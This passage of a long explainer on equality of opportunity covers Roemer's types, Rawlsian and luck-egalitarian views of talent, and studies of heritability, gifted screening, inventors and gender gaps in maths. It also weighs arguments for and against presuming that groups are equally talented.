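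The derivation uses predictions in place of ranks, but people with the same rank in their own groups can get different predictions. Suppose the program predicts that 60 per cent of one group and 30 per cent of the other will pass. A student at the 50th centile of the first group gets a favourable prediction, while one at the 50th centile of the second gets an unfavourable one, so the derivation puts them in different classes. The two predictions correspond to the same ranks in both groups only if the program predicts that the same share of each group will pass, which is statistical parity. Arif Khan and colleagues instead classed predictive parity under formal equality of opportunity. This seems more accurate, because the criterion takes people's qualifications as they are, however they acquired them.

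Heidari and colleagues also proposed their own measure, which is closer to Roemer's approach. It compares the average benefit in each group, and the goal is to raise the lowest average while limiting prediction errors. If the benefit is a job, the average is the group's success rate. With a fixed number of jobs, the lowest rate is as high as possible when all the rates are equal.

### Drawing the types

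Researchers rarely observe effort, so Roemer usually infers it from results. He treats any difference in income within a type as a difference in effort. Anything he leaves out of the circumstances, including native talent and luck, therefore counts as effort. If he defines types only by parents' education, a gifted child ranks high in her type and her talent counts as effort. Roemer called this a politically conservative choice, because it attributes too much to effort and so leads to recommending too little compensation.

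He and his collaborators calculated how much difference it makes to count IQ as a circumstance. They looked for the flat income tax rate that would best equalise opportunities for income, with revenue not needed for public services returned to everyone in equal payments. They first grouped people into three types by their parents' education, then split each type into people with above-average and below-average IQ. The best tax rate rose from 65 to 72 per cent in the United States, from 47 to 70 per cent in the Netherlands, and from zero to 26 per cent in Sweden, but stayed at zero in Denmark.

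The choice between class and race can matter even more. Roemer and the economist Julian Betts studied American men who were 16 in the late 1960s, when schools spent about 2,500 dollars a year per pupil in 1989 prices. To equalise opportunities for earning a good wage on the same budget, schools would have had to spend 5,360 dollars on each child of the least educated parents and 1,110 on each child of the most educated. But this would have done little for black men as a group, whose share of the lowest-paid fifth would have fallen only from 38 to 35 per cent. When Betts and Roemer defined types by race as well as by parents' education, the recommended amounts changed greatly.

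| Pupil | Parents with less education | Parents with more education |
|---|---|---|
| Black | $8,840 | $16,260 |
| White | $2,610 | $679 |

Black children of better-educated parents receive the most, partly because there are few of them, so subsidising them costs little. Betts and Roemer concluded that policies based only on class do almost nothing to reduce racial inequality. An employer that hires the top 30 per cent of each social class can therefore leave large gaps between races. If black applicants rank lower within their class because of discrimination, the employer is treating the effects of discrimination as a lack of effort.

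Using more types is not always better, because if an employer kept adding circumstances, each applicant would eventually be the only member of her type, with nobody to rank her against. Roemer thinks that people are not responsible for anything they did before an age of moral consent, perhaps 16. On this view, an employer hiring 16-year-olds would have no effort to compare, so a lottery would be as fair as any other method.

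### When the job needs ability

Hiring by rank within each group can leave an employer with workers who are much less skilled. In the example with training hours, some of the people hired from B have trained less than everyone in A, including the 700 the employer rejects.

Roemer accepts that ability should sometimes decide. He doesn't think professional basketball teams should give short players equal opportunities, because there are only a few players and millions of fans. But he thinks high schools should let short pupils join their teams, since some of them may become coaches. In medicine, he wants medical schools to admit students on both merit and opportunity, but surgeons to qualify on merit alone, because patients need good surgery. If admitting disadvantaged students to medical school lowered the quality of surgery, he would conclude that society should have helped them earlier.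 By this reasoning, an employer whose new workers serve customers straight away has little reason to hire people by their rank within their own group, unless it can train them quickly.

Equalising opportunities also doesn't require holding different types to different standards. Roemer and Trannoy describe a health ministry that wants rich and poor people to have equal opportunities for a long life. Only the poor get tuberculosis, so the ministry spends more per case of tuberculosis and less per case of cancer than it would if it only wanted to raise average life expectancy. Hospitals treat everyone with the same disease alike, so doctors don't need to know who is rich. A government could similarly spend more on training in poor districts and let employers use a single pass mark.

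### Undeserved talent

Rawls's principle of fair equality of opportunity allows more talented people to have better prospects. Luck egalitarians object that people don't choose their native talent any more than they choose their parents. The American philosopher Richard Arneson made this objection in *Against Rawlsian Equality of Opportunity* (1999). Rawls's remedy for undeserved talent was the difference principle. Arneson argued against giving fair equality of opportunity priority over it, because that puts the prospects of talented people ahead of the needs of the worst off.

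Roemer and Trannoy expect that if societies ever eliminate the effects of family wealth, they may try to eliminate the effects of talent too. They suggest that talented people might then earn no more than others, but could still enjoy their gifts, such as a good singing voice, without being taxed for them. People who believe in self-ownership reject this because they think a person deserves to benefit from a high IQ.

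These views need different assumptions to arrive at statistical parity. Rawls's principle needs talent and motivation to be equally distributed across groups.

If the employer defines types by race and lets talent affect people's rank within their type, it has to assume, like the college that compared Alice and Bob by percentile, that talent and motivation together have the same distribution in every race. It could avoid this assumption by treating a group's distribution of talent as a circumstance, but then it should treat an individual's talent as a circumstance too.

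A luck egalitarian who ranks people within their own type need not assume that the groups are equally talented. Suppose half of group A is talented but only a fifth of group B, and the employer defines types by race and talent together. If it hires the 30 per cent of each type who have tried hardest, it hires 30 per cent of each group. This still assumes that the propensity to make an effort is distributed the same way in every type. The employer also has to hire untalented people at the same rate as talented ones, which few employers would accept.

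## What is known about the distribution of talent and motivation

Rawls's principle leads to equal success rates only if talent and motivation have the same distribution in every group. That is a factual claim, but researchers can't check it directly, because any measure of native talent also reflects upbringing. An intelligence test at age eight measures ability after years of meals, conversation and schooling. Patents and salaries come decades later, after colleges and employers have decided whom to admit and hire.

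### Test scores and native talent

The average IQ score of Dutch 18-year-old conscripts on a nonverbal test rose by 21 points between 1952 and 1982, so the average conscript of 1952 would have scored 79 by the standards of 1982. Block (1995), in *How heritability misleads about race*, used this case to show how strongly IQ responds to ordinary changes in the way people live, though nobody knew what had caused the rise. A country's genes hardly change in thirty years, so the two generations presumably had about the same native talent.

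People often take IQ to show native talent because studies of twins find it highly heritable. *Heritability* is the share of the variation in a trait, within one population, that comes from genetic differences:

heritability = genetic variation / (genetic variation + environmental variation).

If genetic differences account for 60 units of variation and environmental ones for 40, heritability is 60 per cent. If people's surroundings became more alike and environmental variation fell to 15, heritability would rise to 80 per cent with no change in anyone's genes. Block thought that something like this might explain why the heritability of IQ increases with age, from under 20 per cent in infancy to 50 per cent or more in adults. Adults in industrial countries live in more similar conditions than small children, whose homes differ enormously.

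High heritability doesn't mean that genes fix a trait. When only women wore earrings, wearing them was highly heritable because it correlated with a difference in chromosomes. The number of fingers on a hand has low heritability, although genes code for it, because most of the variation comes from accidents and problems before birth.

### Differences within groups and between them

In *The Bell Curve* (1994), Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray argued that the gap of about 15 points between the average IQ scores of white and black Americans was probably partly genetic. One premise was that IQ is about 60 per cent heritable among white people. The philosopher Ned Block answered with an example that the geneticist Richard Lewontin published in 1970. Someone takes two handfuls of seed from the same bag of ordinary corn and grows one in a good nutrient solution and the other in a poor one.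 Conditions are uniform within each plot, so all the variation in height within a plot is genetic and heritability is 100 per cent, but the difference in average height between the plots is entirely environmental.

The example also leaves open the direction of any genetic difference. Suppose the poor solution makes every plant 50 centimetres shorter. If the two handfuls are genetically alike, the plots differ in average height by 50 centimetres. If the deprived seeds are genetically 10 centimetres taller, the plots differ by 40, and if they are 10 centimetres shorter, by 60. Heritability within each plot is 100 per cent in all three cases. A gardener who doesn't know how much the poor solution stunts growth can't tell from the plants which case she has.

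The psychologist Arthur Jensen, whose 1969 article Lewontin was criticising, replied that he had never needed a logical proof, because he claimed only that the more heritable a trait is within two groups, the more likely it is that a gap between them is partly genetic. Block granted that this might be a reasonable guess for someone who knew nothing else about the groups. But we know that environments can shift average IQ by 15 or 20 points and that black Americans have had worse ones. Nobody has measured how many IQ points that difference accounts for, so it could be fewer than the gap, the same or more. Block added that the same kind of guess fails for height. Women are shorter than men, and environment affects height in both sexes, but it would be wrong to conclude that women are short because of deprivation.

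Herrnstein and Murray noted that the Black-white gap in IQ scores was larger among better-off families than among poor ones, and thought environment could not easily explain this. Block replied that Black and white families with the same income may not have the same environment. He cited the anthropologist John Ogbu, who found that minorities with a low, caste-like status scored 10 to 15 points below the majority in several countries, and that the difference seemed to disappear when members of these minorities emigrated. Emigrants may differ from those who stay, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

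Block also reported that about 7 per cent of human genetic variation lies between the major races, and about 85 per cent within ethnic groups. These figures make large genetic differences between races less likely for most traits, but they are averages over many genes, and races do differ in a few traits such as skin colour. Block argued that heritability gives no reason to believe that black and white people differ in native talent, though he didn't try to prove that their native talent is equal.

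### Class and talent that schools overlook

Some gaps between rich and poor children arise because schools don't look for ability among the poor. *Universal screening increases the representation of low-income and minority students* (Card and Giuliano, 2016) studied a large school district in Florida that placed pupils in classes for the gifted. Pupils needed an IQ of at least 130, or 116 if they qualified for subsidised school meals or were still learning English. Until 2005, a child normally got an IQ test only if a parent or teacher proposed it. The district then began giving every second-grade pupil a short nonverbal test and sent those with high scores to a psychologist for the full IQ test, without changing the IQ thresholds.

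Card and Giuliano compared about 40,000 third-grade pupils from the two years before the change with about 38,000 from the two years after it.

| Share of pupils in gifted classes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.3% | 5.5% |
| Poor pupils and English learners | 1.4% | 4.3% |
| Other pupils | 5.1% | 6.6% |
| White | 5.8% | 7.6% |
| Black | 1.1% | 2.7% |
| Hispanic | 2.1% | 5.7% |

Before the screening, white pupils were more than five times as likely as black pupils to be in a gifted class, and afterwards they were less than three times as likely. Some of the increase in gifted placement may reflect an existing trend, but the increase was still large for poor, black and Hispanic pupils after Card and Giuliano allowed for this. The poor pupils and English learners found only through screening had an average IQ of about 124, the same as those whom parents and teachers would have found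 anyway, and a fifth of them scored 130 or more. They had lower marks on school tests, which may be why adults had missed them. When the district stopped the screening for lack of money, the share of gifted pupils fell back to its old level.

These results show that a record based on adults' impressions can miss developed ability, and miss more of it in some groups than in others. They don't show that the groups were equally able at eight. After the change, 7.7 per cent of the better-off pupils had a recorded IQ above 130, and 6.4 per cent of the others had one above 116. If IQ follows a bell curve with the usual spread, a group in which 7.7 per cent exceed 130 should have about 30 per cent above 116. The screening must have missed some pupils, but hardly enough to account for the difference, so a large gap in measured IQ remained. Eight years of unequal childhoods could explain the gap,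 but the study was not designed to test this.

Card and Giuliano warned that they had studied only one district, which had an unusual combination of strict IQ thresholds and a lower threshold for some pupils. *Detection of High Abilities* reports a similar result from a half-hour group test, which identified a larger share of pupils, including girls, than official figures based on nominations. However, comparing a sample with official figures is a weaker method than following one district through a policy change. *Using Standardized Test Scores to Include General Cognitive Ability in Education Research* concludes from such findings that IQ tests are fairer to disadvantaged pupils than human judgement is. That can be true even if the tests don't measure native talent, because they can still measure developed ability more accurately than teachers do.

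### Who becomes an inventor

In *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?*, Bell, Chetty and colleagues (2019) linked patents to tax records for 1.2 million inventors. Children from the richest 1 per cent of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families in the poorer half. The gaps by race and sex were similarly large. Differences in early childhood test scores explained relatively little of any of these gaps.

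We can illustrate what "explained" means here with invented numbers. Suppose 40 per cent of rich children and 10 per cent of poor children have high test scores, and we count future inventors per 10,000 children.

| | Rich children | Poor children |
|---|---|---|
| Inventors among high scorers | 160 | 46 |
| Inventors among the rest | 60 | 6 |
| Inventors among all | 100 | 10 |

If 40 per cent of poor children also had high scores, and their chances of becoming inventors at each score stayed the same, there would be 22 inventors among them instead of 10. Differences in scores therefore account for 12 points of the 90-point gap, and the rest is a difference between children with the same scores.

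The scores measure the ability children have developed, so this calculation does not directly measure their potential. If poverty had already lowered some children's scores, even the 12 points would partly reflect lost opportunity. But school tests may miss whatever makes someone inventive, in which case two children with the same score could still differ in the relevant talent.

Bell and colleagues also found that childhood exposure to invention has a causal effect on later patenting. Children who grow up in a neighbourhood or family with many inventors in one field are more likely to patent in that field. For girls, the effect comes from women inventors in the area. The researchers thought role models or personal contacts were a more likely explanation than better schools, which would be unlikely to have such specific effects.

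Bell and colleagues also observed that women and people from poor families were as under-represented among the inventors of the most influential patents as among inventors in general. Suppose 10 of 100 potential inventors in a group are brilliant. If the group faced an obstacle that only the brilliant found worth overcoming, all 10 would get through, and the group would be better represented among top inventors than among inventors in general. If 80 of the 100 never come across invention, about 8 of the brilliant ones are lost. Bell and colleagues called such people "lost Einsteins". The pattern fits their explanation that these groups lack exposure to invention, but it would also appear if a group had proportionately fewer people with the talent at every level. The evidence on exposure counts against that second explanation.

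### Race and income

Comparisons between races often mix up race and class, because black American families have lower incomes on average. In *Race and Economic Opportunity in the United States*, Chetty, Hendren and colleagues (2020) separated the two by comparing the adult incomes of black and white people whose parents had earned the same, using records of nearly the whole American population from 1989 to 2015. Black men earned less than white men and were less likely to have a job, but there were no such differences among women.

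Brothers and sisters inherit their genes from the same parents, so anyone who attributes the men's gap to a genetic difference in talent has to explain why it doesn't affect the women. Explanations based on how people treat black boys and men don't have this difficulty. But many earlier influences shape income, so the finding can't show how talent was distributed before them. Parents with equal incomes may also differ in wealth or live in very different neighbourhoods.

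Neighbourhoods seem to matter. The gap between black and white men was small in a few areas, mostly ones with little poverty, little racial bias among white residents and many black fathers present. Fewer than 5 per cent of black children grow up in such areas. Black boys who moved to them earlier in childhood did better as adults than those who moved later. Differences between families that move and families that stay can't explain this, because all of these families moved, but early movers might differ from late ones in other ways.

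Income mobility also differs between groups. Chetty and colleagues found that black Americans and American Indians had much lower rates of upward mobility and higher rates of downward mobility than white Americans, while Hispanic Americans were moving up substantially from one generation to the next. A group's average income in one generation is therefore a poor guide to what its members could achieve.

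### Girls, boys and the first year of school

Sex differs from class and race in that boys and girls grow up in the same families and neighbourhoods. A gap between them therefore can't come from poverty, though it can still come from how adults treat them. Martinot, Colnet and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid emergence of a maths gender gap in first grade*, analysed national tests of 2.65 million French children in four successive year groups. The children took the tests when they started first grade, usually at five or six, then again after four months and after a year.

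| Children who started in 2018 | Maths gap | Language gap |
|---|---|---|
| On starting first grade | girls ahead by 0.02 | girls ahead by 0.19 |
| After four months | boys ahead by 0.05 | girls ahead by 0.08 |
| After a year | boys ahead by 0.22 | girls ahead by 0.14 |

The maths gap appeared in every year group, every region and every type of school. It was larger among children from better-off families, at 0.32 standard deviations, compared with 0.26 among those from poorer families.

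Martinot and colleagues tested whether age or schooling produced the maths gap between boys and girls by using the French rule that children start first grade in the calendar year they turn six. A child born in late December has therefore had a year of first grade when a child born a few days later is just starting. Boys were well ahead among the children who had completed the year, but not among those of nearly the same age who were just starting. The gap also grew less than usual in the year the pandemic closed schools.

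Boys and girls had equal average scores on starting school, but boys were over-represented among both the best and the weakest pupils, which matters for selective contests. After a year, there were 2.33 boys for every girl in the top 5 per cent. If boys' scores had differed from girls' only in being 0.22 standard deviations higher on average, the ratio would have been about 1.6. The wider spread of boys' scores probably accounts for much of the remaining difference.

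Martinot and colleagues thought their results gave little support to the idea that a fundamental difference in aptitude causes the gender gap in maths. They suspected that children absorb stereotypes about maths once school presents it as a separate subject, and that teachers and parents may treat boys and girls differently. But their data show when the gap appears, not why. They acknowledged that boys might have a latent advantage that emerges only with formal teaching, or that starting school might bring out differences in competitiveness and anxiety. The tests also changed as the children progressed, and harder tests tended to show larger gaps, though difficulty explained only a little of the growth. At five and six, boys and girls had about the same average developed ability. Ability at that age is a closer measure of potential than a university degree is, but it is still measured several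 years after birth.

### Equal talent as an input

Economists sometimes assume that groups are equally talented in order to measure something else. *The Allocation of Talent and U.S. Economic Growth* (Hsieh, Hurst and colleagues, 2019) estimates how much the American economy gained from opening careers to women and black men. White men made up 94 per cent of US doctors and lawyers in 1960 and 62 per cent in 2010. In the paper's model, each person has a different talent for each of 66 occupations and for work at home, and chooses whichever suits them best. Discrimination by employers and obstacles to training, such as worse schools, reduce what some groups can gain from an occupation. Groups may also differ in how much they like an occupation.

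The model compares each group with white men. If women in an occupation earn as much as men do, its central equation reduces to

women's share / men's share = (relative talent / barrier)^θ.

The left-hand side is the share of women who choose the occupation divided by the share of men who do. Relative talent is women's average talent for the occupation divided by men's, and the barrier is 1 when women face no obstacle. θ measures how readily people change occupation, and Hsieh and colleagues set it at 2.

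Suppose women are a quarter as likely as men to become lawyers. Relative talent divided by the barrier must then be a half, since a half squared is a quarter. This could mean equal talent and a barrier of 2, half the talent and no barrier, or a relative talent of 0.8 and a barrier of 1.6. The number of lawyers is the same in each case, so Hsieh and colleagues set relative talent to 1 in every occupation and calculated the barriers from the data. For white women who became doctors or lawyers, they estimated a barrier of about 10 in 1960 and below 2 in 2010.

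The estimate of economic growth doesn't require women and men to be equally talented, only that their relative talent stays the same over time. Any change in the share of women in an occupation must then come from barriers or preferences. For example, the estimated barrier might fall from 10 to 2 if women are assumed to be as talented as men, and from 5 to 1 if they are assumed to be half as talented, a fivefold fall in both cases. Hsieh and colleagues therefore varied the assumption about relative talent and calculated how much of the growth in market output per person from 1960 to 2010 came from lower barriers.

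| Assumption about talent | Share of growth from lower barriers |
|---|---|
| Every group is equally talented in every occupation | 41.5% |
| The sexes may differ in talent for physically demanding jobs, where women face no barriers | 38.7% |
| All differences between groups that remained in 2010 are differences in talent | 35.8% |

Under the last row's assumption that American employers and schools had no barriers left in 2010, removing earlier barriers still accounts for over a third of the growth. The study is therefore strong evidence that many talented people were in the wrong jobs in 1960, but it is not evidence that groups are equally talented. Hsieh and colleagues put the contribution to growth in output per worker at 15 to 20 per cent in the 2013 version and at 24 per cent in the 2019 version.

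Their one piece of evidence on talent itself was an American aptitude test for teenagers. In 1979, white men averaged 54.3 and white women 53.6. In 1997, the men averaged 55.5 and the women 57.4. They concluded that women seemed no less talented. But the test measures developed ability, and they cited research on racial gaps in the same test as an example of the effects of unequal childhoods, so similar scores don't prove that native talent is equal.

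### Motivation and preferences

Hsieh and colleagues also considered how much of the change came from people's preferences. They argued that if few women were lawyers in 1960 because women disliked the work, law firms would have had to pay the women they hired relatively well. But the pay gap between the sexes was no smaller in skilled occupations than elsewhere, so they concluded that changing preferences explained little of the growth.

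This inference depends on people choosing jobs mainly by talent. When Hsieh and colleagues assumed instead that people choose purely by personal taste, lower barriers accounted for only 5.6 per cent of growth, and barriers and group preferences together for 19.8 per cent. They estimated that about a fifth of workers choose by taste, which put the barriers' share at 37.4 per cent. They noted that for growth it matters little whether discrimination or social norms kept women out of the professions. The distinction is very important for Rawls's principle, which compares people with the same motivation.

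Surveys find that men and women differ on average in their preferences. In 2018 the economists Armin Falk and Johannes Hermle published a study of 80,000 people in 76 countries that covered patience, willingness to take risks, altruism, trust, and readiness to return favours and to punish unfairness. Men and women differed more in richer countries and in those with more equality between the sexes. Falk and Hermle suggested that prosperity and equality let people follow preferences they already have. If that is right, equal opportunity could increase some differences in career choice.

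Critics doubt that these countries have removed social pressure. Thomas Breda, who worked on the French school study, found with other colleagues in 2020 that the stereotype of maths as a male subject is stronger in richer and more equal countries. Comparing countries can't show which explanation is correct, because rich countries differ from poor ones in many ways. Willingness to take risks may affect who starts a long and uncertain training, but it is not the same as Rawls's willingness to develop and use a talent.

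People with the same talent for a subject may also choose differently because of their other talents. Suppose Anna and Ben both score 600 in maths, but Anna scores 650 in reading and Ben 550. Anna has a good reason to study law and Ben to study engineering, even if they are equally ambitious. In a 2019 study of 300,000 fifteen-year-olds in 64 countries, Breda and Napp found that girls' reading scores exceeded their maths scores by much more than boys' did. After they controlled for the difference between each student's two scores, the gap between the sexes in plans to study subjects that rely heavily on maths shrank by about 80 per cent.

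This complicates the assumption that talent is equally distributed, because equal talent for engineering isn't enough for equal rates among engineers if one group has better alternatives. Breda and Napp's finding is compatible with the French study, in which girls' early lead in language did not explain why they fell behind in maths. That study concerns how a gap in maths scores begins at six, while Breda and Napp were explaining plans at fifteen. By fifteen, a girl's relative strengths reflect nine years of school, so we can't infer from them what she would have been best at under different teaching.

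Whether any of these differences counts as a difference in motivation in Rawls's sense depends on whether motivation means what people want now or what they would want with the same opportunities. The same question arose for the workers in Coate and Loury's model. The second meaning fits Rawls's principle better. Under it, a girl who never met an inventor and grows up wanting to be a nurse may be as motivated to invent as a boy whose father holds patents. If she is, her worse prospects of becoming an inventor are unfair, so Bell and colleagues' evidence on exposure is relevant to fairness as well as to innovation.

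The second meaning is harder to apply, though, because surveys can't measure what people would have wanted after a different childhood. Upbringing also influences almost every preference. Anna may prefer law because her parents loved books, and that influence doesn't seem unfair. Someone has to decide which influences count as disadvantages before anyone can say whether motivation in this sense is equally distributed.

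### What no study can show

To measure how native talent is distributed across groups, researchers would have to give children from each group the same environment from conception onwards. They can come closest to this when comparing social classes. Block noted that children from very poor families who are adopted into well-off ones have much higher IQs than their biological parents, but adoption doesn't equalize conditions in the womb, and agencies rarely place children in the poorest homes. When comparing the sexes, researchers can study brothers and sisters, who share a home, but parents and teachers may expect different things of them. Equalizing environments is hardest for race. Block pointed out that black twins placed in randomly chosen homes would take part of their environment with them, because people would still treat them as black.

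Even a perfect experiment would only show how talents develop in the environment the researchers chose. Block illustrated this with phenylketonuria, an inherited condition that used to cause severe intellectual disability. Doctors now prevent the disability with a diet low in the amino acid phenylalanine. Children with the condition seemed to have little intellectual potential on an ordinary diet, but they have far more on the special diet, although their genes are the same. Two groups could likewise have equal potential under one kind of schooling and unequal potential under another, and data from only one kind would not reveal this.

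## Whether equal talent should be presumed

No study can measure how native talent varies between groups, but people who judge whether real contests are fair still need some expectation about it. Someone who expects equal talent will take unequal success rates as a sign of unfairness, while someone without that expectation will want other evidence first. Courts and regulators face the same choice when they decide which side has to explain a gap.

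### What a gap is evidence of

Unequal success rates are strong evidence of unfairness only if fair contests seldom produce them. *Bayes's rule*, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this exact:

odds of unfairness after seeing a gap = odds before × (chance of a gap if the contest is unfair / chance of a gap if it is fair).

Suppose a judge initially thinks a contest is as likely to be unfair as fair, and that an unfair contest shows a gap 90 per cent of the time. If a fair contest shows a gap only 10 per cent of the time, seeing one raises the odds that the contest is unfair from even to 9 to 1, a probability of 90 per cent. If a fair contest shows a gap 60 per cent of the time, the odds rise only to 1.5 to 1, or 60 per cent. The table adds two judges with different initial opinions.

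| Probability of unfairness before seeing the gap | Afterwards, if fair contests show gaps 10% of the time | Afterwards, if fair contests show gaps 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 69% | 27% |
| 50% | 90% | 60% |
| 80% | 97% | 86% |

Presuming equal talent amounts to choosing the middle column. A judge who can't decide between the columns can give them equal weight. Fair contests then show gaps 35 per cent of the time, and a judge who thought there was a 50 per cent chance that a contest was unfair should raise that to 72 per cent after seeing a gap.

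The calculation also depends on whether the contest starts at birth or at the job application. If groups have equal native talent, a gap in hiring is good evidence that something went wrong between birth and the job interview, but weak evidence against the employer, since unequal schools can produce it. Suspecting the employer requires presuming that the applicants are equally able now, which is a stronger and often less plausible claim.

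### Reasons to presume equality

*Defending equality of outcome* (Phillips, 2004) makes a well-known case for judging opportunities by results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Anne Phillips as defending equal outcomes between groups as an indicator of equal opportunity between individuals. Her examples, according to Stanford University's *Equality of Outcome*, were race, gender and political representation. This approach is practical because researchers can count the women in a parliament but can't observe the chances each woman had of getting there. Parliaments suit the argument well because there is no agreement that representing people requires a rare talent, which one sex might have more of.

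Phillips had already discussed a reason for expecting equality in *Equality, pluralism, universality* (2000). She contrasted luck egalitarians, who start from the idea that some people are born with less, with the American philosopher Michael Walzer. Walzer made what he called a "democratic wager" that talents are spread roughly across the population, that no one has a monopoly on the desirable ones and that everyone has something to offer. On this view, when privileges cluster systematically around certain people, the cause must be unfair social structures.

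The wager is about all talents together, so it doesn't imply equal success rates in any one job. One group could have more good singers and another more good engineers. The wager is more useful when the same group trails in every job. Suppose a group were equally likely to be better or worse than its neighbours at each of ten occupations, and the ten talents were unrelated. It would be worse at all ten only once in 1,024 cases, whereas poverty or prejudice could easily hold it back in all of them. But talents are related, since a good memory helps both lawyers and doctors, so chance would produce this pattern more often than that.

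Phillips also thought that luck egalitarians too readily accept successful people's claim that superior talent got them where they are, and leave everyone else to be pitied. An insulting belief can still be true, but holding it does harm if it is false. This leads to a different kind of argument, about the consequences of being wrong.

Let p be the probability that a contest is unfair, M the cost of leaving an unfair contest alone, and C the cost of acting against a fair one. Acting is better on average if p × M is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means

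p > C / (C + M).

If a missed injustice is three times as bad as a false alarm, it makes sense to act at any probability above 25 per cent, so both the judge who ended at 60 per cent and the one who ended at 90 should act. If a false alarm is three times as bad as a missed injustice, the threshold is 75 per cent and only the second judge should act.

How probable equal talent must be to justify acting on it depends on the action. Asking an employer to explain its test is a small burden, and might be worthwhile at a probability of 10 per cent. Forcing the employer to hire from each group at equal rates could turn away better applicants and, in Coate and Loury's model, weaken a group's reason to train. It can therefore be sensible to presume equal talent when deciding whom to investigate but not when deciding on a remedy.

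The two mistakes also differ in how easily people discover them. An employer who wrongly believes that a group lacks talent won't hire its members, and so never sees them do the job well. One who wrongly believes that the groups are equal will hire more people from the weaker group and discover the mistake. This favours presuming equality, though a government that has reformed its schools without closing a gap can always assume that it hasn't reformed them enough.

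### Unequal outcomes without bias

The American economist Thomas Sowell argued against presuming equal talent in *Discrimination and Disparities* (2018). He thought groups would have unequal outcomes even without discrimination or genetic disadvantages. The economist Walter Williams praised the book in his column *Discrimination and Disparities II* (2019) and called the expectation of equal outcomes under those conditions a "seemingly invincible fallacy". A New York Journal of Books review of the book notes that Sowell's earlier books traced inequality to geography, culture and individual choices.

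Part of Sowell's case is arithmetic. Suppose success in some line of work requires five things, and a person has an independent two in three chance of having each. The chance of having all five is (2/3)⁵ = 32/243, or about 13 per cent, so about seven people in eight fail even though each requirement is common. Sowell concluded that very uneven outcomes are normal.

This explains why few individuals succeed, but not why one group does better than another, since two groups with the same chance of meeting each requirement would both succeed 13 per cent of the time. A gap needs some difference in the inputs, but a small one is enough, which supports Sowell. If members of the second group have a 60 per cent chance of meeting each requirement, instead of 67, their success rate is 7.8 per cent, about three fifths of the first group's. But small injustices multiply in the same way, and five slightly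 biased teachers, examiners and managers in a row would produce the same gap as five innocent differences in upbringing. The calculation also assumes that the five requirements are independent. If the same people tend to meet all of them, more people succeed and the gap between the groups is proportionally smaller.

Sowell also pointed to disparities that discrimination seems unlikely to have caused. According to the Hoover Institution's *Discrimination And Disparities With Thomas Sowell*, he cited studies in which first-born and only children scored higher on intelligence tests than younger siblings, which suggested that parents' time and attention matter. He reasoned that if children of the same parents turn out unequal, it is odd to expect equality between groups raised in different ways.

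The birth-order example is a good argument against presuming equal developed ability, but not against presuming equal native talent. Birth order doesn't affect which genes a child inherits, so first-borns and later-borns presumably have the same native talent on average, and the gap between them comes from how their parents raised them. Under Rawls's principle, some of that gap would be unfair if parents' attention is part of a child's social starting place, though most people would not want an employer to correct for it.

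His example from sport is harder to interpret. Black players make up close to 70 per cent of professional American footballers but very few of the kickers. Prejudiced owners can't explain this, because the same owners hire kickers and other players. School coaches who steer black boys away from kicking could explain it, as could the boys' own preferences.

Sowell himself sometimes treated unequal results as evidence of discrimination. In an earlier essay, *Discrimination, Economics, and Culture*, he recalled that before Jackie Robinson joined major-league baseball in 1947, the pitcher Satchel Paige was kept out because he was black, no matter how good he was. The major leagues had no black players then. Fair competition might produce gaps of many sizes, but in a sport with thousands of skilled black players, it would almost never produce a league with none.

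### The egalitarian fallacy

In *Bias in Mental Testing* (1980), Arthur Jensen, the psychologist whose claims about heritability Block criticised, called it the "egalitarian fallacy" to assume that all populations are equal in whatever a test measures, and then to treat any difference in their scores as proof that the test is biased. By comparison, a higher average weight for men than for women does not show that bathroom scales are biased. Jensen wanted to examine the test itself, for example by checking whether a given score predicts the same later performance in both groups, or whether particular questions are unusually hard for one group compared with the other questions.

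Jensen was right that a gap in scores doesn't by itself prove that a test is biased. But each of his checks compares the test with something that may share its bias. Suppose a test and the supervisors who later rate the workers both score group B five points too low. The test will predict the ratings equally well for both groups and pass the first check. If unfamiliar vocabulary makes every question a little harder for group B, no question stands out, and the test passes the second check too.

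Even a test that legitimately passes measures only developed ability, as the warrior contest did. Rejecting the assumption that groups are equally talented gives no reason to assume that they differ. Someone who knows only Jensen's point should remain undecided between the columns of the first table.

### Only x per cent

In *Only X%*, the British philosopher Janet Radcliffe Richards examined the general form of this inference, in which people point out that only x per cent of senior managers are women and leave the listener to conclude that women face injustice. She argued that it confuses two kinds of equality, impartiality and equal results. Impartiality, which she found in John Stuart Mill's *The Subjection of Women* (1869), forbids holding women back without a reason that defenders of the arrangement could themselves accept. She compared society to a race. A woman can object to running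 with a ball and chain whatever she thinks of the race, but a race without chains may still have more male winners.

If two groups finish unequally, she wrote, something about them or their treatment must differ, but the result alone doesn't show what. The cause could be discrimination, differences in circumstances such as having small children, or differences between the groups themselves. She denied that it is reasonable to presume sameness until somebody proves otherwise. That presumption may be right for two things that look alike, as ordinary and ionised water did before chemists could tell them apart. But the sexes differ conspicuously in known ways, so she thought no scientist would presume that they are alike on average in every unknown way. Mill had been agnostic, because nobody had ever treated men and women alike and watched what happened.

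Her argument is weaker for groups without such striking differences. Rich and poor children don't differ by birth in anything like the way boys and girls do, and the conspicuous differences between races are mostly in appearance. Her conclusion that unequal results in general can't be evidence of discrimination is also too strong. By Bayes's rule, a gap is evidence whenever unfair contests produce gaps more often than fair ones. The evidence may be weak, and she is right that it seldom settles the matter.

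She accepted that the inference works in particular cases. If women and men do about equally well at universities that take trouble to treat them alike, and very unequally at others, the second group deserves suspicion. This comparison requires only that the two groups of universities have similar students, which is much easier to check than whether the sexes are equally talented. She also pointed to experiments in which people judge the same essay differently depending on whether it carries a man's or a woman's name. These experiments require no assumption about talent, because the essay is identical.

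Radcliffe Richards accepted some attempts to raise the number of women. If managers underrate women because they are unused to seeing them in charge, a company might appoint more women partly to change that habit. She compared this to a school that asks for a maths teacher who can also teach physics, which does not wrong applicants who know only maths. Such a policy does not depend on assuming equal talent, but someone has to check whether it works, because appointing women who then did the job badly would entrench the prejudice it was meant to remove.

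### The presumption in American law

In law, a presumption determines which side must produce evidence, and a judge can apply it without believing it. American employment law contains such a presumption, though it depends less on assuming equal talent than critics often suppose.

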